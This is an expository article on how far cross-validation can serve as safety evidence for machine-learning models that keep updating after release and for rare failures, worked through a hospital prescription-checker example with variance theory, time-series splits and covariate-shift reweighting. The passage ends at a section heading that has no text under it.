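# Cross-validation as safety evidence for models that keep learning, and its limits for rare failures

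## Cross-validation, and what it means for a model to keep learning

Cross-validation is a statistical method for estimating how well a learning method predicts data it was not trained on. The analyst splits a dataset into parts, trains a model on all but one, tests it on the remaining part, repeats this until each part has been used once for testing, and averages the results. Statisticians have used the method since the 1970s, and developers of machine-learning models (programs whose behaviour comes from data rather than hand-written rules) use it as a routine check before release. Its value as safety evidence is harder to judge when the model keeps learning after release, or when the failures that matter are very rare.

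Suppose a group of hospitals buys a model that checks prescriptions and flags doses that look dangerous. The developer ran ten-fold cross-validation on 10,000 past prescriptions, each labelled with a pharmacist's verdict, and the models agreed with the pharmacists 99% of the time. After release, the model trains every week on the newest prescriptions. About once in a million uses, it fails to flag a dose that could kill. At 200,000 prescriptions a week, the hospitals can expect one such failure every five weeks, and by then the model will have been updated several times since its release.

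The 99% raises two separate doubts. It may no longer describe the model after the updates. The 10,000 prescriptions may also have been too few to show the lethal failure, since a failure that occurs once in a million uses has only about a 1% chance of turning up among them. Switching off the weekly updates would largely address the first doubt but not the second.

### The procedure, step by step

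Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022) define the method formally in *Cross-validation*. They randomly divide n data points, each an input paired with its correct answer, into K equal parts called folds, and use K = 10 in all their numerical work. For each fold, the learning algorithm fits a model to the other K − 1 folds. The analyst then applies that model to the points in the left-out fold and records a loss for each one, a number that is zero when the prediction is exactly right. After K rounds, every point has one loss, and the cross-validation estimate is the average of these losses, (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)/n.

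Cross-validation with six data points and three folds is small enough to do by hand. A hospital wants to predict the length of its next course of an antibiotic, and six past courses lasted 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 days. Its learning method predicts the average of the training data, which is about the crudest method there is. The loss is the absolute difference in days between the predicted and actual lengths. A random draw splits the courses into the folds {2, 8}, {4, 6} and {10, 12}.

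| Fold held out | Courses used for training | Prediction of the fitted model | Losses on the held-out fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 8 | 4, 6, 10, 12 | 8 days | 6 and 0 |
| 4, 6 | 2, 8, 10, 12 | 8 days | 4 and 2 |
| 10, 12 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 days | 5 and 7 |

The six losses add up to 24, so the estimate is 4 days. The hospital then discards all three models and fits the method once more, to all six courses, which gives a prediction of 7 days. The hospital uses this model, but nobody has tested it. The models in the test predicted 8, 8 and 5. The hospital could not test the new model on the same six courses either, because it was fitted to them. Its average loss on them is 3 days, which makes it look more accurate than it is.

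The refit is sensible because the released model learns from more data than any of the test models and will usually do slightly better. But applying the "4 days" estimate to the model that predicts 7 means judging one model by the performance of the method that produced it. That inference is weaker than practitioners tend to assume. For ordinary linear regression, Bates and colleagues prove that the estimate tracks the average error over many possible training sets better than it tracks the error of the model actually fitted.

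A simple train/test split needs no refit. The developer divides the data once, trains on one portion, tests on the other, and can release the same model it tested. However, the held-out data aren't used for training, and the result depends on which data happen to be held out. In the antibiotic example, holding out {2, 8} gives an average loss of 3 days, while holding out {10, 12} gives 6. This dependence fades with a great deal of data. Cross-validation requires K trainings and then one more for the refit, which is impractical for the largest language models, so their developers rely on fixed sets of held-out test questions instead. Most of the limits that matter for safety apply to both procedures.

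Both aim to estimate prediction error, the average loss of a model on new data from a stated source. They normally assume that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each point is drawn separately from one unchanging source, and that future points will be too. Independence fails if the same patient's prescriptions are split across two folds, because the model can then do well on the held-out fold by having trained on that patient's other prescriptions. The assumption of identical distribution fails if the hospitals start to admit different patients or use different drugs.

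*Continual Learning* (Lesort, 2020), a doctoral thesis on networks that learn from a sequence of datasets, explains that the i.i.d. assumption requires a fixed data distribution. Real data distributions rarely stay fixed. *Continual Learning in Practice* (Diethe, Borchert and colleagues, 2019), written by engineers at Amazon, says that most deployed models are built on the assumption of a stationary world, so the checks a company makes at deployment lose their validity over time. That paper was describing a model that stays the same while its surroundings change. Retraining adds another source of change, even though its purpose is to keep the model up to date with the world.

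### Locked models, versions and uninterrupted learning

Whether old test results still apply depends a good deal on how the model changes. In a locked model, the parameters stay fixed during use. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that store what the model has learned. Under versioned updating, the developer lets the model learn after release, but in separate steps, each of which produces a fixed version that someone can test before it is deployed. The hospital model is updated this way, with 52 versions a year. Under uninterrupted learning, the parameters change during use, so test results directly describe only the model as it was when tested. The term "continually learning model" covers both versioned updating and uninterrupted learning.

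Developers have technical reasons to prefer locked models. When a neural network trains on new data, the new learning can overwrite the old so abruptly that researchers call the effect catastrophic forgetting. It is the main subject of Lesort's thesis. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in Transformer, says researchers first saw it in toy models more than 35 years ago and still see it in large language models. The second reason, according to the article, is that if every piece of user feedback changed the weights, malicious users could teach the model to be racist, and well-meaning users could gradually weaken its original training.

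Released language models are therefore mostly fixed between versions. Transformer describes a frontier model's weights as frozen from the day of deployment; when a chatbot appears to remember a user, it is reading notes from a separate database. *SoftModel* (August 2026), a preprint on networks that grow their own structure, says that people almost always train neural models first and then use them with fixed weights. Releases that autumn fit this description. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November and added a separate conversational version of Sol to ChatGPT six days later. Zvi's blog post *AI #195* lists Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic and two new Google models in the same month. Version numbers are weak evidence on their own, since a company could change a model without renumbering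 it, but they agree with the more direct accounts.

Some products are updated much more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues that Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026, reports that the programming-assistant company Cursor retrains its Composer model on users' reactions and can ship a new version every five hours. Each version goes through automatic tests before release, so this is still versioned updating, but the pace leaves little time for any test that takes longer than an afternoon. In factory software, Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) announced a continual learning feature from MVTec that adapts image-recognition models to changing production conditions.

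For general-purpose models, uninterrupted learning remains a research goal. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and his former student Khurram Javed have founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. In a discussion published in September, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge of the model developer Zyphra listed a failure to solve continual learning among the things that might still hold AI back.

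The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reported a November result in which a language model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly, without training. The model submitted an edit in three of the eight sessions under the main protocol, and the best edit raised its accuracy on 490 held-out mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so the edits did not accumulate and the result falls short of a model that keeps learning. The researchers want a person to approve every model made in this way, and The Rio Times found no independent replication.

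The technical report *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a way around the lock and shows clearly why the lock matters for evidence. It points out that a released model's benchmark reports, safety reviews and sign-offs all refer to one exact file. An ordinary update produces a different file, so the developer has to assemble the evidence again. The proposed method relies on compression, which stores each weight rounded to one of a few levels. New knowledge is written only into the gaps between those levels, so rounding the updated weights again returns the released file bit for bit.

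Yet they decline to claim that the old validation still applies, because the model that answers users now computes something different. Their measurements support this. In a run of six successive updates, the score on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, dropped by 8.2 points after the first update alone, while the released file remained exactly recoverable. The file is useful because the operator can return to it if an update goes wrong, but it provides no evidence about the model in service.

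### From an estimate to assurance

Even for a locked model in an unchanging hospital, 99% agreement is an estimate that falls short of assurance, which to engineers means a justified claim that a system is safe or reliable enough for a stated use. Such a claim must specify the system, its use, the period covered, and the tolerable failure rate, none of which the cross-validation result supplies. For the prescription checker, the claim might be that over the next twelve months, in the adult wards of these hospitals, the checker and the pharmacists who review its alarms will together let through fewer than one lethal dose in ten million prescriptions.

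The system includes more than the model. A pharmacist may catch the model's mistakes, which makes the system safer than the model alone. Other parts of the system can also make it less safe. For example, a chatbot with locked weights can behave differently from month to month because the database it reads from has changed. The period matters because an average over past prescriptions doesn't show how long it will hold, so someone has to argue separately that next year's prescriptions will resemble last year's.

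An average error rate can hide the failure whose tolerable rate is in question. Suppose two prescription checkers each raise needless alarms in 1% of cases, and the second also passes a lethal dose once in a million uses. Their error rates are 1.0000% and 1.0001%. The developer could count a lethal miss as 10,000 times worse than a needless alarm, which would make the second checker's true prediction error twice the first's. But the estimate comes from 10,000 held-out prescriptions, and about 99 in 100 such samples contain no lethal miss. In those samples, lethal misses add nothing to the average, however heavily the developer weights them.

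The usual test of an updated model compares it with the previous version. Diethe and colleagues describe the standard battery of deployment tests as a check that a new component at least does not make the system worse, and Jackson and colleagues likewise look for significant regressions before a new version of Composer is released. Such a check is useful and easy to repeat, but it is relative, so small losses can pass it one after another. If each of 52 weekly updates lowered the hospital model's accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, too little for any single comparison to detect, the model would be about five points worse after a year without having failed a test. An assurance claim therefore needs an absolute limit and a measurement of the version in use against it.

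### Two kinds of rare failure

The lethal dose in the hospital example could come about in two quite different ways, and the remedy depends on which it is.

An adult patient may have an inherited enzyme deficiency that makes the standard dose of a certain cancer drug deadly. The model approves the dose because it is standard. Adult wards do see such patients, though very rarely, so the hospitals' records can include them. This is a rare in-distribution failure, because the source of the test data can produce the input and a large enough sample would eventually include it. The required sample size can be calculated, and as such failures get rarer, it soon exceeds the size of most datasets.

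Or the hospitals may open a ward for newborns, whose doses are a small fraction of an adult's, and connect it to a checker trained and tested entirely on adult data. A failure there is an out-of-distribution failure. Another million adult prescriptions would not reveal it, and neither would cross-validation with any number of folds, because it only divides the same adult records differently. Exame makes the general point that tests of new AI models measure behaviour in the situations the evaluators picked. The failure has a frequency near zero in the test data, but it could happen several times a shift from the day the ward opens.

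The boundary is partly a matter of degree, since a clerk might file a newborn under an adult ward once in ten million entries. In practice, it depends on whether more data from the same source would expose the failure within any sample the developer could realistically collect, or whether someone has to think of newborns and collect their prescriptions. Weekly training also moves the boundary. Once the new ward's prescriptions enter the training data, newborns are part of the source the next version learns from, and a new round of cross-validation could include them. The original 99% still applies only to adults, and it might not hold even for them after catastrophic forgetting.

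## What cross-validation estimates when nothing changes

Suppose the hospitals never open the newborn ward, their patients stay much the same from year to year, and nobody updates the prescription checker. Cross-validation's assumptions then hold, but its estimate still describes the learning method better than it describes the released model, and the usual margin of error around the estimate can be far too narrow.

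### The error of one model and the average over many

Bates and colleagues distinguish two quantities an analyst might want. Err_XY is the average loss on new data from the same source for the model fitted to the actual training data, which has inputs X and answers Y. Err is the average of Err_XY over all the training sets of the same size that the source could have produced. In the antibiotic example, Err_XY is the error of the model that predicts 7 days. To find Err, the hospital would have to repeatedly collect six courses, fit a model to each set of six, and average the models' errors. Someone who deploys a particular model mostly cares about Err_XY, while Err may interest a researcher who compares learning methods.

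The estimand of cross-validation, the quantity it actually estimates, is closer to Err. A small change to the antibiotic example shows why. Suppose each of the six courses had lasted three days longer: 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15 days. With the same folds, every prediction in the test and every actual length rises by three days, so the losses stay the same and the estimate is again 4 days. But the released model now predicts 10 days instead of 7. If courses in this hospital average 7 days in the long run, the first model has the lowest average squared error possible for a constant prediction. The second model has the same cross-validation score, but its prediction is three days too high, which adds 9 to its average squared error.

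Bates and colleagues prove a general version of this for ordinary least squares, the standard method for linear regression, with squared error as the loss. They assume that the true relationship is linear and that the noise is normally distributed with constant variance. They again start by shifting the answers. If the analyst adds any linear function of the inputs to the answers, the fit in every fold shifts by exactly that function, so the held-out losses do not change. The cross-validation estimate can therefore depend only on the residuals, the gaps between the actual answers and the values that the full fit assigns to them. Err_XY, the true error of the fitted model, depends on the training data only through the fitted coefficients, because they fully specify the model. Under normal noise, the coefficients and the residuals are statistically independent given the inputs, which is a classical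 result, so the cross-validation estimate and Err_XY are independent too.

A good cross-validation score therefore doesn't show that this particular fit was a lucky one. Bates and colleagues add that an analyst could estimate Err_XY just as well by running cross-validation on a different dataset with the same inputs and fresh answers.

How much this matters depends on how much the error varies from one fitted model to the next. When a model has a few features (input variables) and a lot of data, nearly every training set gives nearly the same model, and the gap between Err and Err_XY is negligible. When the number of features grows in proportion to the data, Err_XY varies around Err by about as much as the estimate does, and the correlation between the estimate and Err_XY goes to zero. Regularisation, which penalises large coefficients, restores some correlation, up to 15% in one simulation.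 The theorem also covers a train/test split followed by a refit. It doesn't cover neural networks, so it is a reason for caution about the prescription checker but doesn't show how large the problem is.

A train/test split without a refit avoids the problem but gives a less precise estimate. When Bates and colleagues held out a fifth of the data in their classification simulations, the split produced intervals more than twice as wide as those from ordinary cross-validation.

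### Why the usual margin of error is too narrow

Analysts usually compute a confidence interval for the estimate by treating the n held-out losses as independent. They divide the standard deviation of the losses by √n to get a standard error, then add and subtract 1.64 standard errors for a 90% interval, or 1.96 for 95%. For the prescription checker, a 1% error rate on 10,000 prescriptions gives a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points and a 95% interval from 0.8% to 1.2%.

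Bates and colleagues tested such intervals in a simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 features, only four of which affected the answer. They sorted cases into two classes using logistic regression with a penalty that favours few features. Even the best possible classifier would have been wrong 20% of the time. The 90% intervals should have missed the true error 10% of the time, but missed it 31% of the time. The standard formula underestimated the variance by a factor of about 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. Coverage was also poor in an ordinary linear regression with 20 features until the sample reached 400.

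The cause is that every data point both trains and tests. Two points in the same fold face the same fitted model, and if that model is bad, both losses tend to be high. Two points in different folds face different models, but each point helped to train the model that tests the other, and the two models share most of their training data. The variance of the average loss is therefore

var(ē) = (1/n)·a₁ + ((n/K − 1)/n)·a₂ + ((n − n/K)/n)·a₃,

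where a₁ is the variance of a single loss, a₂ the covariance of two losses in the same fold, and a₃ the covariance of two losses in different folds. The usual interval sets a₂ and a₃ to zero. With 90 points and ten folds, the three weights are 1/90, 8/90 and 81/90, so even a tiny covariance between folds counts heavily. An average correlation of about 2% between losses is enough to produce the 2.65-fold error in the simulation.

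One run of cross-validation cannot supply the missing terms. According to Bates and colleagues, Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no unbiased estimator of this variance can be computed from a single run. Intuitively, a disturbance common to all the losses looks the same within one run as a higher or lower true error. The analyst therefore has to add assumptions or do more computation.

Nested cross-validation, which Bates and colleagues propose, takes the second route. With ten folds, the analyst sets one aside, runs ordinary cross-validation on the other nine, then fits a model to all nine and tests it on the tenth. The squared gap between the cross-validation estimate and this test result reflects both the error of the estimate, which the analyst wants to know, and the noise from testing on one small fold. The analyst estimates that noise from the spread of losses within the fold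 and subtracts it. Averaging the remainder over many random splits gives an unbiased estimate of the average squared gap between the cross-validation estimate and the fitted model's true error, for a slightly smaller training set.

In a setup like the first simulation, nested cross-validation cut the rate of misses from 28% to 13%, against a target of 10%. On real data about crime in American communities, with samples of only 50, its intervals still missed 14% of the time, compared with 24% for ordinary intervals. Nested cross-validation also needs about 1,000 times as many model fits as the ordinary version. That took seconds for a logistic regression, but for a model that takes a day to train, ordinary ten-fold cross-validation would take ten days and the nested version about 27 years.

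### When the ordinary interval is valid

Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, show that the usual interval is sound under conditions that many learning methods meet. They prove that the cross-validation estimate follows a normal distribution in large samples if the data are i.i.d. and the learning method is stable. Stability depends on how much the loss on a test point changes when one training point is replaced with a fresh one, beyond the change in the average loss over all test points. The mean square of that change must shrink faster than 1/n as the number of training points, n, grows. Nearest-neighbour methods and decision trees can meet this condition, as can stochastic gradient descent, which trains most neural networks through small successive corrections.

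Experiments tested the result on records of particle collisions and flight delays, using training sets of 700 to 11,000 points and deliberately stable versions of each learning method. The 95% intervals covered the true value about 95% of the time, even with 700 points, and were narrower than the alternatives.

When the same methods were made less stable, the intervals for a single method remained reliable, but the tests of whether one method beats another declared a winner too often. Only a test on one held-out set kept to its stated error rate. The difference between two methods' losses varies less from point to point than the losses themselves do, so the same instability has a larger relative effect on the comparison. Developers who judge an update by comparing it with its predecessor can therefore be misled even when the error estimate for each model is reliable.

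The same kind of interval can be valid for Bayle and colleagues and miss 31% of the time for Bates and colleagues, partly because of sample size and partly because the two groups estimate different quantities. Bayle and colleagues' interval is for the average true error of the K models fitted during that run. *Asymptotics of Cross-Validation* (Austern and Zhou, 2020) proves a similar large-sample result for the expected error over training sets, under stricter conditions. The variance in that result includes the extra variation from fitting a different model to each training set.

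| Target | Meaning in the antibiotic example | Route to an interval |
|---|---|---|
| Err_XY | Error of the released model, which predicts 7 days | Nested cross-validation, from Bates and colleagues |
| Err | Average error over all the models that six courses could have produced | Large-sample theory of Austern and Zhou, for a slightly smaller training set |
| Average error of the fold models | Average error of the three test models, which predict 8, 8 and 5 days | Large-sample theory of Bayle and colleagues |

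Lei's monograph *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) gives central limit theorems for both the error of the fold models and the expected error. These two errors are close when the choice of training set hardly affects the error. The choice matters a good deal with 90 observations and 1,000 features, and Bates and colleagues think that stability may fail in that case. They also tried Austern and Zhou's variance estimate on a linear regression with 20 features. It gave intervals about twice as wide as those from nested cross-validation at 200 observations, and became reasonable at around 800. The interval from 0.8% to 1.2% for the prescription checker is therefore plausible if the checker's learning method is stable and 10,000 prescriptions are plenty for a model of its size.

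This theory does not give a useful confidence interval for the rate of lethal misses. When each loss is either 0 or 1, one of the variance estimates that Bayle and colleagues prove valid reduces to the error rate times one minus the error rate. If the 10,000 prescriptions contain no lethal miss, as is almost certain, the measured error rate and the variance estimate are both zero, and the 95% interval runs from zero to zero.

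### An exact account of the variance

O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, go further and derive an identity for the variance that holds at every sample size. It rests on the double role of each data point. Let vᵢ be point i's share of all the testing and wᵢ its share of all the training, so that each set of shares adds up to 1. The largest part of the variance is then

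σ_V² Σvᵢ² + σ_T² Σwᵢ² + 2γ₀ Σvᵢwᵢ.

Here σ_V² measures how much points differ in their expected loss when held out, and σ_T² measures how much they differ in their effect on the fitted model's true error when used for training. The covariance between these two effects is γ₀. For instance, a 30-day course of the antibiotic would have a very large loss when held out, and would pull the prediction away from the typical course when included in the training data. The full identity adds terms for the joint effects of two or more points.

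In K-fold cross-validation, each point is in the test set exactly once and in the training set K − 1 times, so every share equals 1/n and the expression takes its smallest possible value. Repeated random splits test some points more often than others, which adds variance. K-fold is therefore optimal to first order among schemes that train on the same fraction of the data, if the joint effects are small. Its first-order variance also does not depend on the number of folds, as long as each fit depends only on its own training set. O'Connell and Speiser use this to reject the common belief that leave-one-out cross-validation (one fold per data point) has high variance because its training sets overlap so much.

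The formula was tested against simulations of a simple smoothing method, with samples of 250 to 1,000 points. Across 51 combinations of design, sample size and measure of error, the measured variance was between 0.992 and 1.060 times the predicted variance.

The identity also explains two ways an analyst can overstate the precision of a safety figure. The first is to repeat cross-validation with new random folds and report the spread of the results. That spread is usually tiny, because it reflects only the random assignment to folds and omits the much larger uncertainty about which data happened to be in the sample. The second is to use the ordinary standard error, which omits the terms σ_T² and 2γ₀. These terms vanish in large samples if the analyst evaluates the model with the same smooth loss that training minimised. They generally remain if the analyst uses a different loss. In the simulation,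 they made up 45% of the first-order variance for the squared error of predicted probabilities, a common measure. Safety evaluations often use a different loss. For example, a hospital may measure dangerous doses even though the model was trained to minimise a more convenient loss.

Two of the conditions behind the identity matter most for models that keep learning. The data must be i.i.d., and the fitted model must not depend on the order of its training data.

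### Does cross-validation assess the learning procedure?

The gap between Err and Err_XY suggests an argument for using cross-validation on continually learning models. The owner of a locked model wants to know that model's error, which cross-validation tracks poorly. The hospitals replace their model every week but keep the same learning procedure all year, so if cross-validation assesses the procedure, it assesses what they continue to use.

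This reasoning is sound in some cases. Suppose that each week the developer discards the old weights and trains a new model from scratch on a fresh sample of 10,000 prescriptions from an unchanging source. Each version's error is then an independent draw with an average of Err, and cross-validation on any week's data gives a slightly pessimistic estimate of that average. Most of the argument also holds if the developer retrains from scratch on a growing pool of data. Successive versions would have correlated errors because they share much of their data, but more data normally makes a model better, so the old estimate would tend to overstate the error of later versions.

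Even in these cases, an average over versions can hide a dangerous one. If 51 of the year's versions make mistakes on 0.5% of prescriptions and one makes mistakes on 26.5%, the average is still 1%, but the hospitals would use the dangerous version for a week. A good estimate of Err would not reveal this, but testing that version on a few hundred fresh prescriptions probably would.

The argument no longer holds when the developer starts each update from last week's weights and adjusts them to the newest data, because the result then depends on the order of the data and on the starting weights. For example, one variant of the antibiotic model starts with the length of the first course as its prediction, then moves the prediction halfway towards the length of each later course. Its final prediction is 10.1 days if the six original courses arrive from shortest to longest, and 3.9 days if they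 arrive from longest to shortest. The original method, which averages the training data, predicts 7 days in either case. The starting prediction also matters. A new course of 8 days moves a prediction of 4 days up to 6, but a prediction of 12 days down to 10.

O'Connell and Speiser's identity does not cover such a rule, because a point's influence depends on its place in the sequence. Bayle and colleagues allow fits that depend on order, so order alone does not invalidate cross-validation when the data are i.i.d. But their result also requires stability, and the halfway rule is unstable because the latest course always accounts for half of the prediction, however many courses came before it. To be stable, an update rule generally has to give each new point less influence as data accumulate. The theory that would justify the interval is therefore in tension with the purpose of continual learning,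 which is to let recent data change the model.

Ordinary cross-validation on the pooled prescriptions would also assess the wrong procedure, because it shuffles the data and trains each test model from scratch. To match the real procedure more closely, the developer could leave out a tenth of the prescriptions from every week, replay all 52 updates in their original order, test the final version on the prescriptions left out, and repeat this for each tenth. That would take 520 updates, compared with about half a million for nested cross-validation. The replays would use the real update rule, but all ten would follow the same weeks in the same order. They would therefore show how well the procedure did on one history, but not how much worse it might have done on another.

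The analyst has to resample whole streams of data to estimate the average error over histories, the counterpart of Err for sequential updating. A stream is everything the model learned from, in order, from release to the test. Twenty unconnected hospital groups that each updated their own copy of the checker would supply twenty streams, and the spread of errors among the copies would show how much the error depends on the history.

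A developer usually has one stream, which gives one result and no measure of spread. The 52 weekly versions do not provide a measure of spread either, because each starts from the previous version's weights. Shuffling the weeks to create artificial streams works only if their order carries no information, so it fails whenever the data drift. Researchers can build many task sequences in the laboratory and keep some for testing, but a deployed product has only one history. When a model learns from people's reactions to its output, as Cursor's Composer does, that history also depends on the model. A different early version would have drawn different reactions, which the developer's records do not contain.

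## Theory for drifting data and changing models

The prescriptions a hospital collects over a year break the i.i.d. assumption in three ways. Neighbouring records depend on each other, the distribution of records drifts as wards and patients change, and the checker's alarms affect the records it later learns from. Each violation distorts a cross-validation score differently and needs its own correction.

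### Dependence between neighbouring records

Suppose doctors renew each prescription daily for ten days, and the pharmacist gives the same verdict each time. The 10,000 records then contain only 1,000 separate decisions, and after shuffling, almost every held-out prescription has copies in the training folds. A model that only memorised its training data would score close to 100%. The usual formula for the standard error also divides by √10,000 although only 1,000 decisions are independent, which can make the confidence interval about three times too narrow.

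Keeping all of a patient's records in one fold removes the copies. Dependence over time is harder to remove because it fades gradually. In a flu outbreak, for example, this week's prescriptions resemble last week's, even for different patients. Statisticians and forecasters have developed several ways to split such data, and *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič, 2019) describes and compares most of them.

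| Split | Procedure for 52 weeks of prescriptions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Each fold is a run of about five consecutive weeks | Weeks on either side of a boundary still resemble each other |
| Blocked with a gap | As above, but training omits the weeks next to the held-out block | Less training data |
| Purged | Training omits records whose labels depend on events during the held-out block | The analyst must know which period each label depends on |
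| Repeated holdout | The analyst picks several random dates, and each time trains on the weeks before and tests on the weeks after | Each fit uses only part of the data |
| Progressive | The model trains on the weeks so far and is ready for a test on the next block, which then joins the training data | Early tests use models with little training |

Purging comes from finance, where a label often depends on later events. A hospital could likewise label a prescription by whether the patient came to harm within 30 days. The label of a prescription written ten days before the held-out block would then depend partly on events inside the block. Purging removes that prescription from the training data, and analysts often also drop data from a short period after the block.

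With blocked and purged splits, a model can still train on data from July and be tested on June. This makes the test easier than real use, because the model has data from both before and after the test period. Repeated holdout and progressive testing avoid this by always testing on data that comes after the training data.

Ordinary shuffled folds can still work for autoregressive models, a common type of forecasting model. These predict the next value of a series from a fixed number of earlier values, such as tomorrow's use of an antibiotic from its use over the past seven days. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) show in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* that standard K-fold cross-validation is valid for purely autoregressive models whose errors are uncorrelated. In the antibiotic example, this means the seven earlier values account for the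 dependence between days, and the errors are only new noise. If the model used just one earlier day when the dependence lasted a week, the errors would be correlated and the shuffled folds would leak information again.

Caceres and Hyndman's *CVar {forecast}* documents an R function that cross-validates an autoregressive model and uses the Ljung-Box test to check for correlation among the errors. According to the function's description in Quantargo's *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model*, if the test finds correlation, the cross-validated error may be too low and analysts should not use it.

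Passing the test may not make cross-validation unbiased. Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, argues that it remains biased in general, even for vector autoregressions (which forecast several series together) and for models whose errors are unpredictable from the past. One source of bias is that held-out errors can affect the training data. For example, Monday's unpredictable error is part of Monday's value, which is an input for Tuesday's forecast. If Monday is in the held-out fold and Tuesday is in the training data, the fitted model already depends slightly on the error it will be tested on. One day has little influence on a model fitted to thousands, so this dependence should matter most in short series.

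Cerqueira and colleagues tested 11 ways of estimating error on 62 real time series of half-hourly, hourly or daily values. For each series, they computed the estimates from the first 70% of the values, refitted the model to all of that 70%, and measured its actual error on the remaining 30%. Half of the series were stationary, meaning that their mean, variance and correlations over time stayed constant. Ordinary shuffled cross-validation had the best average rank on these 31 series but was among the worst on the 31 non-stationary ones, where the simple and repeated holdouts did best. Across all 62, the cross-validation methods tended to understate the error and the time-ordered methods to overstate it, which is usually the less dangerous mistake in a safety claim.

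Even among stationary processes, the ranking of methods varied. In simulations of three such processes, each with 1,000 series of 200 values, progressive testing in blocks ranked best for one process and worst for another. Varying the length of the series from 100 to 3,000 values made no noticeable difference. The ranks show only which method came closest to the true error, not whether it was close enough. The choice of split also matters for detectors of unusual events, according to Hespeler, Moriano and colleagues (2025) in *Temporal cross-validation impacts multivariate time series subsequence anomaly detection evaluation*.

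### Drift in the source

Even a perfect time-ordered split only tests changes that have already happened. Take a less accurate prescription checker than before. Patients with kidney failure account for 1% of its 10,000 past prescriptions, and the model gets 40% of these wrong because a normal dose can build up in their blood. It gets 2% of the others wrong. Cross-validation reports

0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 2% = 2.38%.

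The hospitals then take over a regional dialysis centre, and the share of kidney patients rises to 30%. The model is no worse for any individual patient than it was before, but its overall error is now

0.30 × 40% + 0.70 × 2% = 13.4%.

The usual 95% interval around the original estimate is about 2.1% to 2.7%, so it does not indicate such a change. Statisticians call this kind of change covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for any given input stays the same.

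If the hospitals know the new shares, they can correct the estimate without labelling any new prescriptions. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, multiply each held-out loss by a weight, the frequency of that input in use divided by its frequency in the test data. For kidney patients the weight is 0.30/0.01 = 30, and for everyone else it is 0.70/0.99, or about 0.707. The 10,000 prescriptions include 100 for kidney patients, with 40 mistakes, and 9,900 others, with 198 mistakes. The corrected estimate is therefore

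(40 × 30 + 198 × 0.707) / 10,000 = 13.4%.

The weighting works because the average over the test source multiplies each loss by its frequency there, while the weight divides by that frequency and multiplies by the frequency in the new source. This leaves the average over the new source. For leave-one-out cross-validation, Sugiyama and colleagues show that the weighted estimate on average equals the error of a model trained on n − 1 points. This holds for any loss, model or learning method, as long as the weights are finite and known.

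They also used the method to tune models. In a simulated regression with 150 training points, the setting chosen by weighted cross-validation had an average test error of 0.077, compared with 0.356 for ordinary cross-validation and 0.069 for the best available setting. The benefit was smaller on 14 datasets from brain-computer interfaces, which turn electrical signals from the scalp into commands. The researchers had to estimate the weights for these datasets from unlabelled recordings. Weighted cross-validation led to a better classifier than ordinary cross-validation on three datasets and an equally good one on the other 11.

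The correction makes the estimate less precise. In the hospital example, the 40 mistakes on 100 prescriptions for kidney patients account for about 90% of the new estimate. One more mistake on a kidney patient would raise it by 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.007 for any other patient. Treating the losses as independent gives a 95% interval from about 9.7% to 17.1%, which is 12 times as wide as before the correction.

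The estimate is less reliable if the group is rarer in the old data. Suppose only one past prescription in 10,000 was for a kidney patient, so each carries a weight of 3,000. A sample of 10,000 contains none about 37% of the time, and the estimate is then about 1.4%. With exactly one such prescription, the estimate is about 1.4% if the model gets it right and 31.4% if it gets it wrong. The average over many samples is still 13.4%, in line with the theorem, but a hospital with one sample gets a figure far from the true rate.

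If the old source had no kidney patients, their weight would be 0.30/0, which is undefined. Software might not raise an error, because no record in the sample has that weight. Every other patient would get a weight of 0.70, and the estimate would be 0.70 × 2% = 1.4%, lower than the uncorrected 2%. The only warning sign would be that the weights average 0.70 instead of 1, and analysts would remove it if they rescaled the weights to average 1, a common way to steady the estimate. Weighting therefore helps with groups that are rare in the old data, but not with the newborns, who were absent from it.

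In practice the weights are usually unknown as well. Counting kidney patients among new admissions is easy, but a real prescription has many features, and any combination of them may have become more or less common. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift* reports that estimating the old and new distributions separately and dividing the new by the old tends to work poorly. *On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2016) notes that this ratio can vary enormously where the old probability is tiny. According to *Stratified Learning* (2021), the variance of weighted error estimates may also rise sharply with the number of features.

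*Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) reduces the variance with a control variate, a quantity that has a known true average and varies by chance along with the estimate. The weights can serve as the control variate because their true average is 1. If a sample contains 130 kidney prescriptions instead of the expected 100, the weights' average is well above 1, and the analyst can adjust the estimate downwards.

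Another remedy is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1, which shrinks the large ones. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes the exponent as a trade-off between correcting the shift and keeping the variance low. That compromise can be sensible for training a model but would be risky for a safety estimate. With an exponent of one half, the kidney patients' weight drops from 30 to about 5.5, and the estimate falls from 13.4% to 3.9%. The interval around it would be much narrower and exclude the true error.

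Weighting also fails if the right answer changes. If new guidelines halve the safe dose of a drug, some old "safe" verdicts become wrong, and reweighting the old records cannot correct them.

### When the model changes its own data

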